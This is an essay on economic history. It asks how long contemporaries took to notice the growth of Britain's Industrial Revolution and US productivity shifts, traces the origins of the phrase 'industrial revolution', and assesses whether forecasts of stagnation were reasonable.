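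Feinstein thought that most of the working class had to wait almost a century for any economic benefit. Historians also disagree about why wages grew so little while output per head was rising. Allen attributes it to the kind of technical change taking place, while Crafts and Mills attribute it to population growth. In Crafts and Mills's model, population growth lowers the real wage and technical progress raises it. They estimate that wages would stay level with population growth of 0.4% a year before 1760 and 1.5% after it. Population growth reached 1.5% a year at the end of the Napoleonic Wars, which used up nearly all of the new room for population to grow without wages falling.

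They then ran the model with different histories. If technical progress had continued at its old pace while population grew as it did, real wages in 1840 would have been 12% of their 1780 level. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since people would have married later and died sooner long before wages fell that far. Without the unusual boost to population from earlier marriage and fewer deaths from epidemics, wages would have risen by 1.15% a year from 1780 to 1840, rather than the actual 0.15%. The model leaves out any effect of population on invention, so the exact numbers should be treated with caution. Allen also found that population had a large effect. In his calculation, real wages would have been 46% higher in 1840 than in 1780 if population had not grown at all.

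If this account is right, wages showed growth only by not collapsing. In principle, a contemporary could have inferred rising productivity from level pay and a fast-growing population, as Bouscasse and his colleagues do. By 1821 he would have had three censuses, but he would also have needed a reliable price index, and historians with far better records still disagree about whether real wages rose by an eighth or by nearly a half. Most people compared their pay with the price of bread, so two generations of level wages looked to them like no change.

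### American productivity in the 1970s and 1990s

Economists in the late twentieth century had quarterly official accounts, computers, and a professional interest in spotting changes of trend, but they had the same trouble detecting them. American labour productivity, or output per hour of work, grew by about 3% a year until the mid-1960s, slowed to about 1.5% in the 1970s, and returned to nearly 3% in the late 1990s. These shifts were larger than the British one of the 1820s, and the yearly swings were smaller.

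*Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) uses forecasts published at the time to trace when economists noticed the productivity slowdown that researchers usually date to 1973. Early in 1970 the president's Council of Economic Advisers put trend productivity growth at 2.8% a year. It lowered the estimate to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. The Council therefore took about six years to reach the figure economists now accept, and academic economists did not begin to agree that growth had slowed until the late 1970s. According to Kahn and Rich's *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, economists widely believe that this delay led officials to overestimate what the economy could produce and set interest rates too low, which contributed to the inflation that followed.

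The speed-up began around 1996. The table shows three estimates of trend growth, published each January or February, in per cent a year.

| Source | 1995 | 1997 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Council of Economic Advisers | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

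None of the three estimates was higher in 1997 than in 1995, although the new trend had already begun. The largest changes came in 2000, and the two official bodies lowered their estimates again after the 2001 recession. In 1997 the economist Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, put the trend at 1.1%, the average of the previous 23 years. Robert Gordon, a specialist on productivity, estimated it at 1.85% in 1999, 2.25% in 2000 and 2.5% in 2003.

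Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule closely reproduced these economists' forecasts. Each year, the forecaster moves the estimate of trend growth a fixed fraction of the way towards that year's actual growth. Their main value for the fraction is 0.115. If the estimated trend is 1.5% and growth in a given year is 3%, the new estimate is 1.5 + 0.115 × 1.5, or about 1.7%. Under this rule, forecasters take in 46% of a lasting change after five years and 90% only after nineteen. The economists had good reason to adjust this slowly, because with a larger fraction they would have kept mistaking ordinary booms for lasting changes.

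The formula for permanent shocks, n = 8s²/d², gives a similar answer. Edge and colleagues note that the typical yearly swing in productivity growth (s) was about as large as the shifts (d). If the two are equal, n is 8 years on each side of the shift.

Economists can do somewhat better by using other information. Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, an earlier version of this work, found that productivity figures alone could not establish that growth had changed in the 1990s. They added wages and consumer spending, both per hour of work, because standard growth theory implies that all three follow the same long-run trend. Their model estimates the probability that the economy is in a fast-growth or a slow-growth regime. With all three series, and only the data available at the time, an economist would have seen the probability of fast growth rise clearly in 1998 and reach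 near certainty in 1999. Kahn and Rich describe this as detection within two years, although they built the model afterwards, when the change was already known. The 2003 paper adds that the switch became reasonably certain only with data to the end of 1999.

The model did less well later. From the middle of 2005 it showed signs of a return to slow growth, because measured wages were growing slowly. The statistics office then revised the wage figures upwards, the signs disappeared, and in November 2006 Kahn and Rich reported that the trend remained strong. But Goto, Jacobs and van Norden (2025), in *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth*, estimate that trend growth in output per hour fell steeply after 2000 and was close to 1% by 2022, so the signs in 2005 may have been closer to the truth than the 2006 report.

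Estimates of past growth keep changing too. The Congressional Budget Office first estimated trend productivity growth (growth in output not explained by more labour and capital) at 1.3% for 1999, but since a revision in 2021 its estimate has been about twice that. Its estimate for 2008 started at 1.2% and ended below zero. Goto and colleagues found that such changes come partly from statistical offices revising their data for years after publication, but more from growth in later years, which shows whether a good year began a lasting rise. Estimates that use only the data available at the time tend to lag behind turning points, most clearly around 2001. After twelve more years of data, the standard error of the estimated trend is still about half its initial size for output per hour, and about 60% for the broader measure that also accounts for capital.

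## Who noticed the change, and when it was called an industrial revolution

Even with quarterly accounts, economists took years to agree that American productivity growth had changed. Eighteenth-century Britons had no such accounts, but many wrote that their country was changing fast. Corfield (2014) collected their remarks in *Britain's Political, Cultural & Industrial Revolutions* and argued that they were describing something like an industrial revolution long before historians adopted the name.

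Several of these writers used the word "revolution", which at the time could also mean the turn of a wheel or the orbit of a planet. After 1688, when William of Orange replaced James II, it usually meant a change of government, but writers also applied it to trade, manners and clothes. In 1754 a contributor to *The Connoisseur*, a London weekly, reported "extraordinary revolutions" in dress. The word alone therefore proves little. It matters more whether the writer had noticed new machines and factories, faster growth of total output, or a lasting rise in output per head.

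### British observers from 1728 to 1815

Daniel Defoe, the author of *Robinson Crusoe*, wrote in 1728 of a "Revolution of Trade" that had changed the nature of things. He argued that the poor now worked for money instead of a cottage and a lord's livery, and he traced the change back to the sixteenth century. Corfield thinks he exaggerated, because money wages took a very long time to spread. Defoe had noticed the growth of commerce, which is one part of total output, and he wrote forty years before the first water frame. He may still have been responding to real growth, since he grew up during the late-seventeenth-century burst of growth that Crafts and Mills found, which had faded by 1728.

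In 1754 a writer in the *Gentleman's Magazine* claimed that anyone who had toured England thirty years earlier would now find "a land of enchantment", no more like the old England than Borneo or Madagascar. On Crafts and Mills's figures, output per head had risen by about 8% in those thirty years. The writer named no machines and gave no figures, so he doesn't clearly show any of the three kinds of recognition. His enthusiasm is a warning that people can be amazed by new goods and buildings while average output hardly grows.

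Henry Homer was more specific in 1767, when he wrote that there had never been "a more astonishing Revolution" than the recent one in English transport, meaning the new canals and turnpikes (roads that charged a toll). He thought the English had been freed from the cautious habits of their forefathers. This is close to recognising new machines and factories, although he was describing public works. Homer did not say that the country would keep getting richer, but nine years later Smith expected cheaper transport to help make it richer.

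In 1788 Arthur Young, who wrote mainly about farming, saw that the new spinning machines were moving from cotton into wool, and wrote that "a revolution is making". Wool was an old and very large industry, so he was seeing technical progress spread beyond the new cotton industry as it happened. He recognised the importance of the machines, but he was writing about one trade and made no claim about national output or output per head.

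In 1807 the poet Robert Southey published a book of letters that he presented as translations from a Spanish traveller called Espriella. The traveller doubts that any kingdom has ever changed so much in so few years without violent upheaval. He writes that since George III came to the throne in 1760, London has doubled in size, taxes have risen fivefold, money has lost much of its value, canals have come to cross the whole island, and Britain has lost an empire in America and gained another in the East. He considers the steam engine almost as important as the invention of printing.

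Southey saw the machines and factories, and his list suggests a country that was producing much more in total. He chose roughly the same starting date as later historians. But he did not say that the average person produced or earned more than before. He also described the manufacturing system as "carried to its utmost point", even though it had barely begun. Corfield notes that he left out population growth, although officials had taken the first census six years earlier.

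Robert Owen, who managed the cotton mills at New Lanark in Scotland, published *Observations on the Effect of the Manufacturing System* in 1815. Corfield points out that Owen expected readers to know what the manufacturing system was, so the idea must have been fairly common by then. Owen was mainly concerned with what factories did to people's health and morals. He recognised factories as a new way of organising work and life, which is different from recognising a change in the rate of growth.

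Corfield finds that writers became more optimistic as the century went on and increasingly expected further change instead of a return to the old ways. In 1791 the chemist and clergyman Joseph Priestley thought that the spread of education would bring "great revolutions". The boldest forecast in her collection is by J. A. Etzler, whose book *The Paradise within the Reach of All Men, without Labour* appeared in Pittsburgh in about 1833 and in London in 1836. Etzler expected machinery and natural forces to provide a thousand times more than people could want. He was predicting a rise in output per head, and had not noticed that growth had already sped up.

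### How many people noticed?

Corfield's collection shows that some people noticed the change, but not how many, because she was looking for writers who remarked on it. Riello and O'Brien (2004), in *Reconstructing the Industrial Revolution*, a London School of Economics working paper, are much more sceptical. They think it would stretch the sources to say that very many educated Britons in the thirty or forty years after the Napoleonic Wars understood that they were living through a change that mattered to the whole world. They list Jane Austen, Wordsworth, Keats, Edmund Burke and the classical economists among those who seemed unaware of it.

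They count Owen and Patrick Colquhoun, the magistrate who revised Gregory King's table of incomes, among the few who had some sense of a break with the past. Colquhoun's 1814 treatise on the wealth of the British Empire and later books such as G. R. Porter's *Progress of the Nation* come closest to recognising the growth of total output. Riello and O'Brien describe a line of such writers who measured and celebrated the country's increasing wealth. These writers were the successors of the political arithmeticians, and many of them were more interested in Britain's lead over its rivals than in average income.

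Geography partly explains why contemporaries were slow to notice the change. Much of southern England, East Anglia, Wales, Scotland and Ireland had few signs of industry before the middle of the nineteenth century. The aristocracy and most of the literary elite lived in the country and spent the season in London or Bath. Politicians paid more attention to overseas trade and the official export figures than to factories. According to Riello and O'Brien, a sense that change was widespread and irreversible developed only gradually before 1848.

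Even people who lived near the new industry could see only parts of it, and most of what they published was gloomy. Riello and O'Brien quote Southey's later complaint that the manufacturing system did harm "in proportion to the wealth it creates". Southey acknowledged the wealth but focused on the squalor. Readers of such books would have learned much about Manchester's slums but little about whether the country's income per head was rising.

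### What foreign visitors saw

Riello and O'Brien's main evidence is accounts by foreigners who visited Britain between the end of the Napoleonic Wars in 1815 and the Great Exhibition of 1851. They examined about 90 diaries and travel books and used about 70, written by American, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Spanish, Swedish and Swiss visitors. They warn that the sample is not representative. Many of these visitors toured mills, mines, bridges and shipyards, so they were more likely than most people to comment on industry.

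Technical experts and industrial spies came to Britain in the eighteenth century to study particular processes, and most of them thought its advantage lay in specific machines or in industries such as iron. They usually admired the quality of British goods. Other travellers described a hard-working people who also feasted often, idled on Mondays and drank a good deal. But Riello and O'Brien find no clear sense in these accounts that Britain was different in kind from other countries.

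This changed after 1815, when tourists began to visit factories as well as cathedrals and castles. The political writer Alexis de Tocqueville described thirty or forty factories rising on the hills as he approached Manchester, and a visitor named Escher compared the chimneys to Egyptian obelisks. The French socialist Flora Tristan wrote that a steam engine of 500 horsepower filled the soul with terror. Visitors now saw a new kind of economy, and most disliked what it did to people. They described workers with hardly any leisure, and hoped their own countries could have the machines without the slums. They also thought less of the products. Escher judged English calicoes much worse than continental ones.

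The contrast between the two centuries is suggestive, but it has weaknesses. Riello and O'Brien's systematic sample starts in 1815, and they refer to earlier travellers only for comparison. War had kept most continental visitors away for about twenty years, so those who came afterwards saw two decades of change at once. They also came with political motives. Britain had just led the coalition that defeated Napoleon, and many people on the continent believed, wrongly in Riello and O'Brien's view, that it had won because its economy was so modern. French visitors worried about disorder at home, and American visitors wanted to show that their young country could do better. One American, Nathaniel Carter, toured a Manchester cotton mill and called it far inferior to some in his own country.

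The visitors were also not good at judging the economy as a whole. They recorded what was strange to them and left out what Britain shared with their own countries. The German travel writer Johann Georg Kohl was unusual in noticing, in the early 1840s, that small domestic cloth-makers survived around Leeds. The economist Michel Chevalier complained that foreigners had gaped at the ships, the gaslights and the height of the chimneys without asking where the wealth came from.

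A few visitors thought about where the change was heading. Charles Dupin, a professor of mechanics in Paris, thought France could do what England had done since the last quarter of the eighteenth century, and do it faster. The German writer Friedrich von Raumer, who visited in 1835, thought other nations were moving "at an accelerated pace in the same track", and that England would lose nothing by it. Neither man measured output per head, but both saw the change as a path that a country could stay on and others could join, which is closer to the idea of lasting growth than anything in Southey.

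Other visitors expected the boom to pass. The Italian traveller Giacomo Beltrami compared commercial industry to the moon, saying that it wanes or moves elsewhere and leaves a large population in misery. In 1851 the Swiss steelmaker Johann Conrad Fischer found Boulton and Watt's Soho works in decay, forty years after his first visit, and took it as a sign of how glory passes. The trend in British output per head had turned upward between his visits, but he could not have learned that from the state of one old factory.

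### The phrase before Toynbee

None of the British writers in Corfield's collection used the phrase "industrial revolution". It began in French, and for decades it was much more common on the continent than in Britain. The table shows that others used it long before Arnold Toynbee, the Oxford economist many books credit with it. His lectures on the Industrial Revolution were published in 1884. Most of the table's entries come from Coleman (1989), *Myth, history and the Industrial Revolution*. The 1799 letter comes from Riello and O'Brien, and the newspaper headline comes from Katigbak, *The mythic and etymological origins of “The Industrial Revolution”*.

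| Date | Writer | Where the phrase appears | What it referred to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1799 | Louis-Guillaume Otto, a French diplomat | A letter | A change beginning in France |
| 1827 | *Le Moniteur universel*, a Paris newspaper | A headline | New techniques in French industry |
| 1837 | Jérôme-Adolphe Blanqui, French economist | *Histoire de l'économie politique* | Machinery in England and its wider social effects |
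| 1839 | Natalis Briavoinne, Belgian writer | *De l'industrie en Belgique* | Industry, population, trade and wealth in Europe |
| 1844 | Friedrich Engels | Articles in *Vorwärts!* | The creation of an industrial working class in England |
| 1845 | Engels | *The Condition of the Working Class in England* | Textile machines, steam engines and what they did to society |
| 1848 | John Stuart Mill | *Principles of Political Economy* | The effect of opening a country to foreign trade |
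| 1865 | W. S. Jevons, English economist | *The Coal Question* | A single passing mention |
| 1867 | Karl Marx | *Capital*, volume 1 | Machinery and the factory |
| 1883 | H. M. Hyndman, English socialist | *The Historical Basis of Socialism in England* | English class history, following Marx and Engels |
| 1884 | Arnold Toynbee | *Lectures on the Industrial Revolution* | The change from regulation to competition, and its social costs |

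It isn't certain which French economist first used the phrase "industrial revolution". Riello and O'Brien list the chemist and politician Jean-Antoine Chaptal as using it in 1819. Raška, in *Průmyslová revoluce jako vyprávění o západní modernizaci*, a Czech study of how historians have told the story of the Industrial Revolution, thinks the economist Jean-Baptiste Say was probably first, in the 1820s. Coleman describes most of these French uses as little more than literary comparisons that stressed the power of the new spinning machines or steam engines in a textile town such as Rouen.

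The economist Jérôme-Adolphe Blanqui wrote in 1837 that the industrial revolution had taken possession of England. Some accounts wrongly credit his more famous younger brother, Louis-Auguste, who spent much of his life in prison for revolutionary plots. Jérôme-Adolphe had toured England and Scotland in the autumn of 1823 and published a book about it, so he was well placed to make comparisons with England.

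Briavoinne used the phrase as a chapter title two years later and wrote that by 1770 the industrial revolution had taken on a definite character in England. He thought France led in science and England in industry. He also discussed the growth of population, trade and wealth, which brought him closer to the modern meaning than other early users, but he could not measure growth in output per head.

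The most ambitious early use of the term was by Engels, the son of a German textile manufacturer, who came to work in the Manchester branch of his father's firm in 1842. *The Condition of England. I. The Eighteenth Century*, which he wrote in February 1844 and published that summer in a German newspaper in Paris, begins with the observation that the age of revolution had apparently passed England by. Engels thought this was an illusion. He wrote that England had gone through a greater upheaval than any other country since the middle of the previous century, and that it was all the more important because it had happened so quietly. He dated its start to seventy or eighty years earlier, between 1764 and 1774.

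Engels described very well a change that people had failed to recognise, and he did so while it was happening. He went on to compare a political revolution in France, a philosophical one in Germany and a social one in England. Raška, drawing on the historian Gareth Stedman Jones, connects this scheme with the German socialist Moses Hess, who had given the three nations similar roles in 1841. So Engels already had part of his interpretation before he came to Manchester, and he fitted the city into it.

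In his 1845 book, Engels wrote that it was well known that the textile inventions and the steam engine had caused an industrial revolution. Coleman thinks he was referring to the earlier French uses of the phrase, since it appears in none of the book's main English sources. The book begins with an idyllic picture of rural weavers, whose lives were quiet and comfortable but mentally dead. In Engels's account, machines destroyed this way of life and gathered the weavers in towns, where they turned first to theft, then to breaking machines, and finally to organising. He saw the industrial revolution as a disaster that had also created the class that would free itself.

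Engels's forecast was much less successful than his description. He expected the crisis of the whole social order to begin once Parliament repealed the Corn Laws and introduced the People's Charter, a programme that would have given all men the vote. Parliament repealed the Corn Laws in 1846 but never adopted the Charter, and the revolution did not come. In another 1844 essay, which criticised political economy, he argued against Malthus that science, like population, grows geometrically, so mankind's productive power had no fixed limit. He therefore came close to expecting output per head to keep rising, though he believed society would first have to abolish private property.

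Riello and O'Brien also list Marx's *Communist Manifesto* of 1848 among the early uses. Coleman says the phrase appears in a draft of the *Manifesto* but not in the final version, and he seems to be right. Marx and Engels did write in the final version that steam and machinery had revolutionised industrial production, which is nearly the same idea.

The phrase meant much less to Mill. In the first edition of his *Principles* he wrote that opening a country to foreign trade sometimes works "a complete industrial revolution" in it, and in later editions he weakened this to "a sort of industrial revolution". He was not talking about Britain's machines. Mill forecast the stationary state in the same book, while the historian Thomas Babington Macaulay, who forecast in 1830 that Britain would be far richer a century later, did not use the phrase. Whether a writer used it is therefore a poor guide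 to whether he expected growth to last.

### Why continental writers used it first

French writers of the 1820s had lived through the French Revolution or grown up in its aftermath, and they saw another revolution in 1830, so revolution was an obvious comparison for a change in industry. Riello and O'Brien add that people on the continent wanted to explain how Britain had beaten Napoleon, and could contrast its industrial success with France's failed political revolution.

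Coleman argues that to the English of the early nineteenth century, "revolution" suggested the violence in France and was something that happened to foreigners. Macaulay called the settlement of 1688 "our last revolution". Inventors and mill owners did not threaten the government, so people had little reason to call them revolutionaries.

The adjective "industrial" was also a problem, because "industry" still usually meant hard work, the opposite of idleness. Adam Smith used it this way when he wrote that a porter's industry could find employment only in a great town. An English reader of the 1830s might therefore have taken "industrial revolution" to mean a sudden increase in hard work. English writers used "manufactures" or "trade" for what people now call industry.

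In the 1830s, some British writers described the change as a revolution, though they did not use the phrase "industrial revolution". Peter Gaskell, whose book on the manufacturing population Engels used heavily, wrote in 1833 that steam-driven machinery had caused one of the most striking revolutions ever seen in the condition of a large part of a nation. Edward Baines wrote in 1835 that the textile inventions had been as great a revolution in manufactures as printing had been in literature.

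Coming from abroad probably also helped. Blanqui, Say and Engels all knew Britain at first hand but had grown up elsewhere, so they could compare it with another country. People who had always lived in Lancashire could compare it only with its own past, which they would have had to remember or look up. But this can't be the whole explanation, because several of the early French uses of the term, including the 1827 headline, were about France. The example of a political revolution seems to have mattered more than a foreigner's view of Britain.

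Raška mentions another common explanation, that British thinkers were too committed to empiricism, the view that knowledge comes from experience, to use the word "revolution" for anything but political events. That is hard to test, and British writers were willing to call changes in dress, trade and transport revolutions. Raška also says that nobody has satisfactorily explained why English writers ignored Engels's book for forty years, even though he and Marx had lived in England and worked with English labour leaders. One practical reason is that no English translation appeared until 1887 in New York and 1892 in London.

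### What Toynbee did with the phrase

Toynbee gave his lectures at Balliol College, Oxford, between October 1881 and the summer of 1882. He died in 1883, aged thirty, and the book that appeared the next year came partly from his students' notes. His successors credited him with inventing the phrase. (Accounts sometimes get the date wrong as well. Katigbak, who knows that the phrase was older, puts Toynbee's supposed coinage in 1888.)

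Historians corrected this in stages. In 1922 Anna Bezanson published a short article on early uses of the phrase, from which Katigbak takes the 1827 headline. In 1953 G. N. Clark published a lecture that discussed Blanqui, Engels and Mill but, according to Coleman, still treated Toynbee as the person who mattered. Coleman himself credits Engels, as the first to use the phrase repeatedly and to make it the name of a great historical event. Stedman Jones takes a similar view, and the title of his essay credits Engels with inventing the catastrophic conception of the Industrial Revolution.

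Toynbee probably got the phrase from his reading. He had read Mill and Jevons, and he referred to Marx's *Capital*, which did not appear in English until 1887. Raška thinks he met the idea in the French translation. Coleman is more cautious and says nobody can know exactly why he chose the phrase. Toynbee was religious, wanted the middle classes and the state to bring about reform, and took care to separate himself from Marx. But his picture of sudden change, a lost rural world and suffering workers has much in common with Engels's.

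He made the phrase ordinary English. His book was the first to use it in the title, and the timing helped, because by the 1880s Britons were talking about foreign competition and "industrial" questions, and a royal commission was investigating the depression of trade and industry. Textbooks soon repeated his account. By 1914 more than half of the tutorial classes run by the Workers' Educational Association, which taught adults in their spare time, were studying economics and economic history.

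### From machines and class to growth

Toynbee thought the essential change was that competition replaced the old regulation of trade and work. He also emphasised new technology and the harm done to working people. Howe shows in *State versus Market in the early historiography of the Industrial Revolution* how these ideas became part of British politics, where supporters of free trade and supporters of tariffs each dated the change in a way that suited their policy. Supporters of free trade tended to describe a sudden revolution that began once mercantilism, the old policy of state control over trade, had lost its force. Supporters of tariffs, such as the historians W. J. Ashley and William Cunningham, saw a long evolution that the state had encouraged.

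These historians did write about wealth. Around 1890 Henry de Beltgens Gibbins, a free trader, claimed that the Industrial Revolution had increased England's wealth tenfold. If he meant total annual output, he was roughly right. In Crafts and Mills's simplest trend, total output grew about ninefold between 1781 and 1890, but they estimate that output per head little more than doubled. Gibbins did not separate the two and had no reliable series for either.

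Cunningham admitted in *The Industrial Revolution* that there were "no adequate means of gauging" how fast and how violent the change of 1770 to 1840 had been. Historians therefore defined the revolution by what they could find in documents. Paul Mantoux's history, published in French in 1906 and in English in 1928, was mainly about the rise of the factory. H. G. Wells told a very large public in 1920 that the Industrial Revolution had brought a "new barbarism", and trade unionists learned about it as the time when their own struggles began.

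Growth became central to accounts of the Industrial Revolution only when economists began to reconstruct national accounts for earlier centuries. In 1960 the American economist W. W. Rostow described a British "take-off" into lasting growth in the last two decades of the eighteenth century. Deane and Cole published their estimates of national income in 1962, and Crafts lowered the growth rates in a 1985 book. By then, Coleman complained, quantitative historians had reduced the Industrial Revolution to growth rates for output, capital, productivity and population.

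This changed what it meant to say that the Industrial Revolution had happened. Mokyr notes that growing doubts about the phrase came mainly from evidence that early growth was slower than historians had believed. That evidence would hardly have troubled Engels, who defined the change by the machines, the towns and the new working class. All of these were visible in Manchester whether national output per head was growing by 0.3% or 1.5% a year.

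Coleman objected that the new approach ignored the people who had lived through the change. He found almost no contemporary writing in the bibliographies of the quantitative textbooks, and thought historians should take seriously what people believed they were witnessing, even when their views were partial or prejudiced. He is right that growth rates leave out most of what people noticed. But the writings of Southey, Owen and Engels can't replace growth rates, because Southey and Owen did not ask whether the average Briton was producing more each year, and none of the three had a way to tell.

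## Whether stagnation was a reasonable forecast

Economists in 1800 could not measure output per head, but they could look at what had happened to other countries that grew rich. As far as anyone knew, growth in those countries had always stopped. Smith, Malthus and Ricardo may therefore have drawn the right conclusion from the evidence they had, even though Britain turned out to be an exception.

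### Booms that faded

The historical sociologist Jack Goldstone called these earlier booms efflorescences, or flowerings. In *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history* (2002), he argued that many societies before the Industrial Revolution had gone through bursts of growth in which population and living standards rose together, towns grew and techniques improved. His *Dating the Great Divergence* (2021) lists Athens under Pericles, Rome under the Antonine emperors, Song China, Baghdad under the caliphs, Europe in the age of the cathedrals, Renaissance Italy and the Dutch Golden Age.

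In Goldstone's account, an efflorescence starts with a cluster of improvements that raise productivity. Fast growth lasts a few decades, until the improvements have spread through the economy. Population growth then uses up any further gains. People usually keep the new techniques, so they may stay richer than their ancestors for generations, but income per head stops rising.

The Dutch case mattered most to British observers because it was recent and nearby. From the 1540s to the 1590s, income per head in Holland, the richest Dutch province, rose by about 56% while its population grew by 37%. The Dutch had better ships, fisheries, farms and breweries, used wind and peat for energy, and took over trade that Antwerp lost through war. Holland's total output kept growing until the 1640s, having quadrupled in a century, and then hardly grew for about 150 years. In 1800–1807 income per head was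 only 4.4% higher than in the 1590s.

That rise of 56% in fifty years is about 0.9% a year. At the British rate after 1822, output per head would rise by about 67% over fifty years. A Dutch merchant in the 1590s and a British one in 1872 could therefore have looked back on similar growth over the previous fifty years, although the Dutch boom in income per head had ended while the British one continued.

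van Zanden and van Leeuwen (2011), in *The GDP of Holland between 1347 and 1807*, describe Holland's growth as almost continuous but highly unstable. Their reading suits a history of several centuries. For someone trying to forecast the next fifty years in 1640, Goldstone's is more useful, and even van Zanden and van Leeuwen find that productivity growth was important only until the 1620s.

Earlier booms in England had also faded. According to Goldstone, nearly all the growth in English income per head between the 1270s and the 1750s came in two half-centuries, 1350–1400 and 1650–1700, and population fell in both. An observer in 1750 with perfect figures would have found that income per head had grown by 0.18% a year since 1700, the same as the average rate over the previous four centuries.

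In *Dating the Great Divergence*, a reply to an earlier version of Goldstone's paper, Broadberry (2020) objects that the term efflorescence covers two different patterns. In Italy, incomes rose after the Black Death and fell back when the population recovered. In Britain and Holland, they rose and then stayed on a plateau, from which the next boom could start. Broadberry also points out that Britain's income per head and population grew at the same time in the eighteenth century, a combination economists usually take as the mark of modern growth.

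This is a good reason not to have expected Britain to become poor again, but it does not show that a contemporary should have expected growth to continue. Growth could still have stopped at a plateau, rather like the stationary state that Smith and Mill described. Macfarlane, in *E.A. Wrigley and the Riddle of the World*, quotes Wrigley's view that until almost the middle of the nineteenth century it was still reasonable to fear that England would go the way of Holland.

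Wrigley adds that, on past experience, the faster an economy grew, the sooner and more abruptly its growth would stop. This is why the persistence of British growth puzzles him more than its start.

### How much forty good years should count

Bayes' rule can show how much a run of good years should have changed a reasonable person's mind. The numbers here are only illustrative.

Suppose that one boom in twenty lasts, so that out of 1,000 booms, 50 last and 950 fade. Suppose also that 90% of the booms that last produce forty good years in a row, but only 30% of those that fade do. Then 45 lasting booms and 285 fading ones produce forty good years. Someone who has seen forty good years could be in any of these 330 booms, so the chance that his boom will last is 45/330, or about 14%.

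The same calculation is shorter in odds. One in twenty means odds of 1 to 19, and the evidence multiplies them by three:

1/19 × 3 = 3/19, or 3 chances in 22

For a lasting boom to be as probable as a passing one, the evidence would have to be nineteen times as likely in a lasting boom. If 30% of passing booms produce forty good years, such a run is at most 3.3 times as likely in a lasting boom, even if every lasting boom produces one. A longer run would be stronger evidence, since fewer passing booms survive that long, but Holland's total output grew for a century before it stopped growing.

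A strict count of Goldstone's seven booms gives no lasting ones, so even 1 in 20 is generous. But Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for small samples, adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of cases, which gives 1 in 9. The choice of cases also matters. Goldstone's *Urbanization, Citizenship, and Economic Growth in the Long Run* describes the historian Bas van Bavel's comparison of four commercial societies: Iraq under the Abbasid caliphs, Renaissance Italy, Holland and the United Kingdom. With only the three cases before the United Kingdom, the rule gives 1 in 5, and forty good years would raise that to 43%.

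What people knew about coal and steam could have made a bigger difference. Suppose a boom can last only if the country has a fuel that takes up no farmland and can drive machines. If none of the seven earlier booms had one, Laplace's rule puts the chance that a passing boom has one at 1 in 9, so Britain's coal and steam engines multiply the odds that its boom would last by nine. But the Dutch had burned peat, which also came from plants that grew long ago. If peat counts as a similar case, the chance is 2 in 9, and coal and steam multiply the odds by only 4.5.

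| Starting chance that a boom lasts | After forty good years | With coal and steam, if Dutch peat counts | With coal and steam, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3% | 12% | 21% |
| 1 in 20 | 14% | 42% | 59% |
| 1 in 9 | 27% | 63% | 77% |

These figures make the evidence look stronger than it was. Coal and steam helped cause the good years, so treating them and the good years as separate evidence counts some of the evidence twice. The calculation also assumes that fuel decides whether growth lasts, which Wrigley concluded with hindsight. A contemporary could have replied that coal already supplied half of the country's energy in 1700, and that the late-seventeenth-century boom had faded anyway.

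Steam engines that could turn machinery were better evidence than coal fires that growth could continue, but water still supplied more of industry's power than steam did when Ricardo published in 1817. He also had not seen forty years of faster growth per head. Given this evidence, it was reasonable for him to expect growth to stop. By 1848, Mill had much better evidence for doubting that it would.

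### Malthus and Ricardo against the record

Malthus's account fits the half-century before he wrote fairly well. Goldstone compares several estimates of how British farms' food output per person changed between 1750 and 1800. Gregory Clark finds a fall of 35%, and Robert Allen finds a fall of about 25%, as do Nuvolari and Ricci. Broadberry and his co-authors find a rise of about 5%, but Goldstone thinks their livestock figures are too high. Studies of diet and height also suggest a decline. Poorer young men were getting shorter, and in the early 1790s England went from exporting grain to importing it.

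For a long time, wages also looked much as Malthus would have expected. Conversable Economist's *Is the US Economy Having an Engels' Pause* (2019) quotes Allen's comparison for 1780 to 1840, when output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%, so most of the extra output did not go to workers. But the rise in output per worker counts against his theory. England's population roughly doubled over those sixty years, and Malthus's theory implies that output per worker should have fallen as more people worked the same land.

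Ricardo's forecast did worse. In *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, a chapter of his *Structure and Change in Economic History* (1981), the economic historian Douglass North writes that rent's share of national income fell by half in the decades after Ricardo wrote, while total income rose. Modern estimates also show that the rate of profit doubled in the first half of the nineteenth century, when Ricardo's theory implied a fall. North slightly overstates the theory when he says that rising rents would absorb any increase in productivity, because Ricardo thought that better farming methods could lower rents for a while. But Ricardo did expect rents to rise and profits to fall over the long run.

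Ricardo has a partial defence, since he made an exception for countries that import food freely, as Britain did after 1846. But North's figures start before 1846, so imports cannot explain all of the fall in rent's share.

Smith's forecast is harder to fault. North thinks Smith failed because he predicted moderate growth and national income then grew at an unprecedented rate for eighty years. That criticism is fair for total output, but output per head kept to its slow trend until the 1820s, so Smith's forecast of gradual improvement held for more than forty years.

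### Macaulay and Southey

Macaulay was a spokesman for the optimists. In 1829 Southey published his *Colloquies*, where he discusses the state of the country with the ghost of Sir Thomas More. Macaulay reviewed it harshly in 1830 in *Southey's Colloquies on Society* (reprinted by Econlib in 2018).

According to Macaulay, Southey thought the country appeared to be heading for destruction, though he trusted in God's mercy. Southey believed the English had been best off in the generation before the Reformation. He also thought manufacturing tended to concentrate wealth, and compared great capitalists to pikes eating the smaller fish in a pond.

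Macaulay imagined what Britain would be like in 1930. He hedged by writing "We prophesy nothing", but he plainly expected something like the picture he drew. The table compares his picture with Britain as it was in 1930.

| Macaulay's picture of 1930 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Fifty million people in "these islands" | About 49 million in Britain and Ireland together |
| People better fed, clothed and housed than in 1830 | Correct on average; on Crafts and Mills's trend, output per head had more than doubled by 1913 |
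| Rich farmland to the tops of Ben Nevis and Helvellyn | Wrong; Britain imported much of its food instead |
| Machines built on undiscovered principles in every house | Partly right; Michael Faraday discovered the principle of the electric generator in 1831, but many houses still had no electricity in 1930 |
| No highways but railways, and no travel except by steam | Wrong; cars and buses filled the roads |
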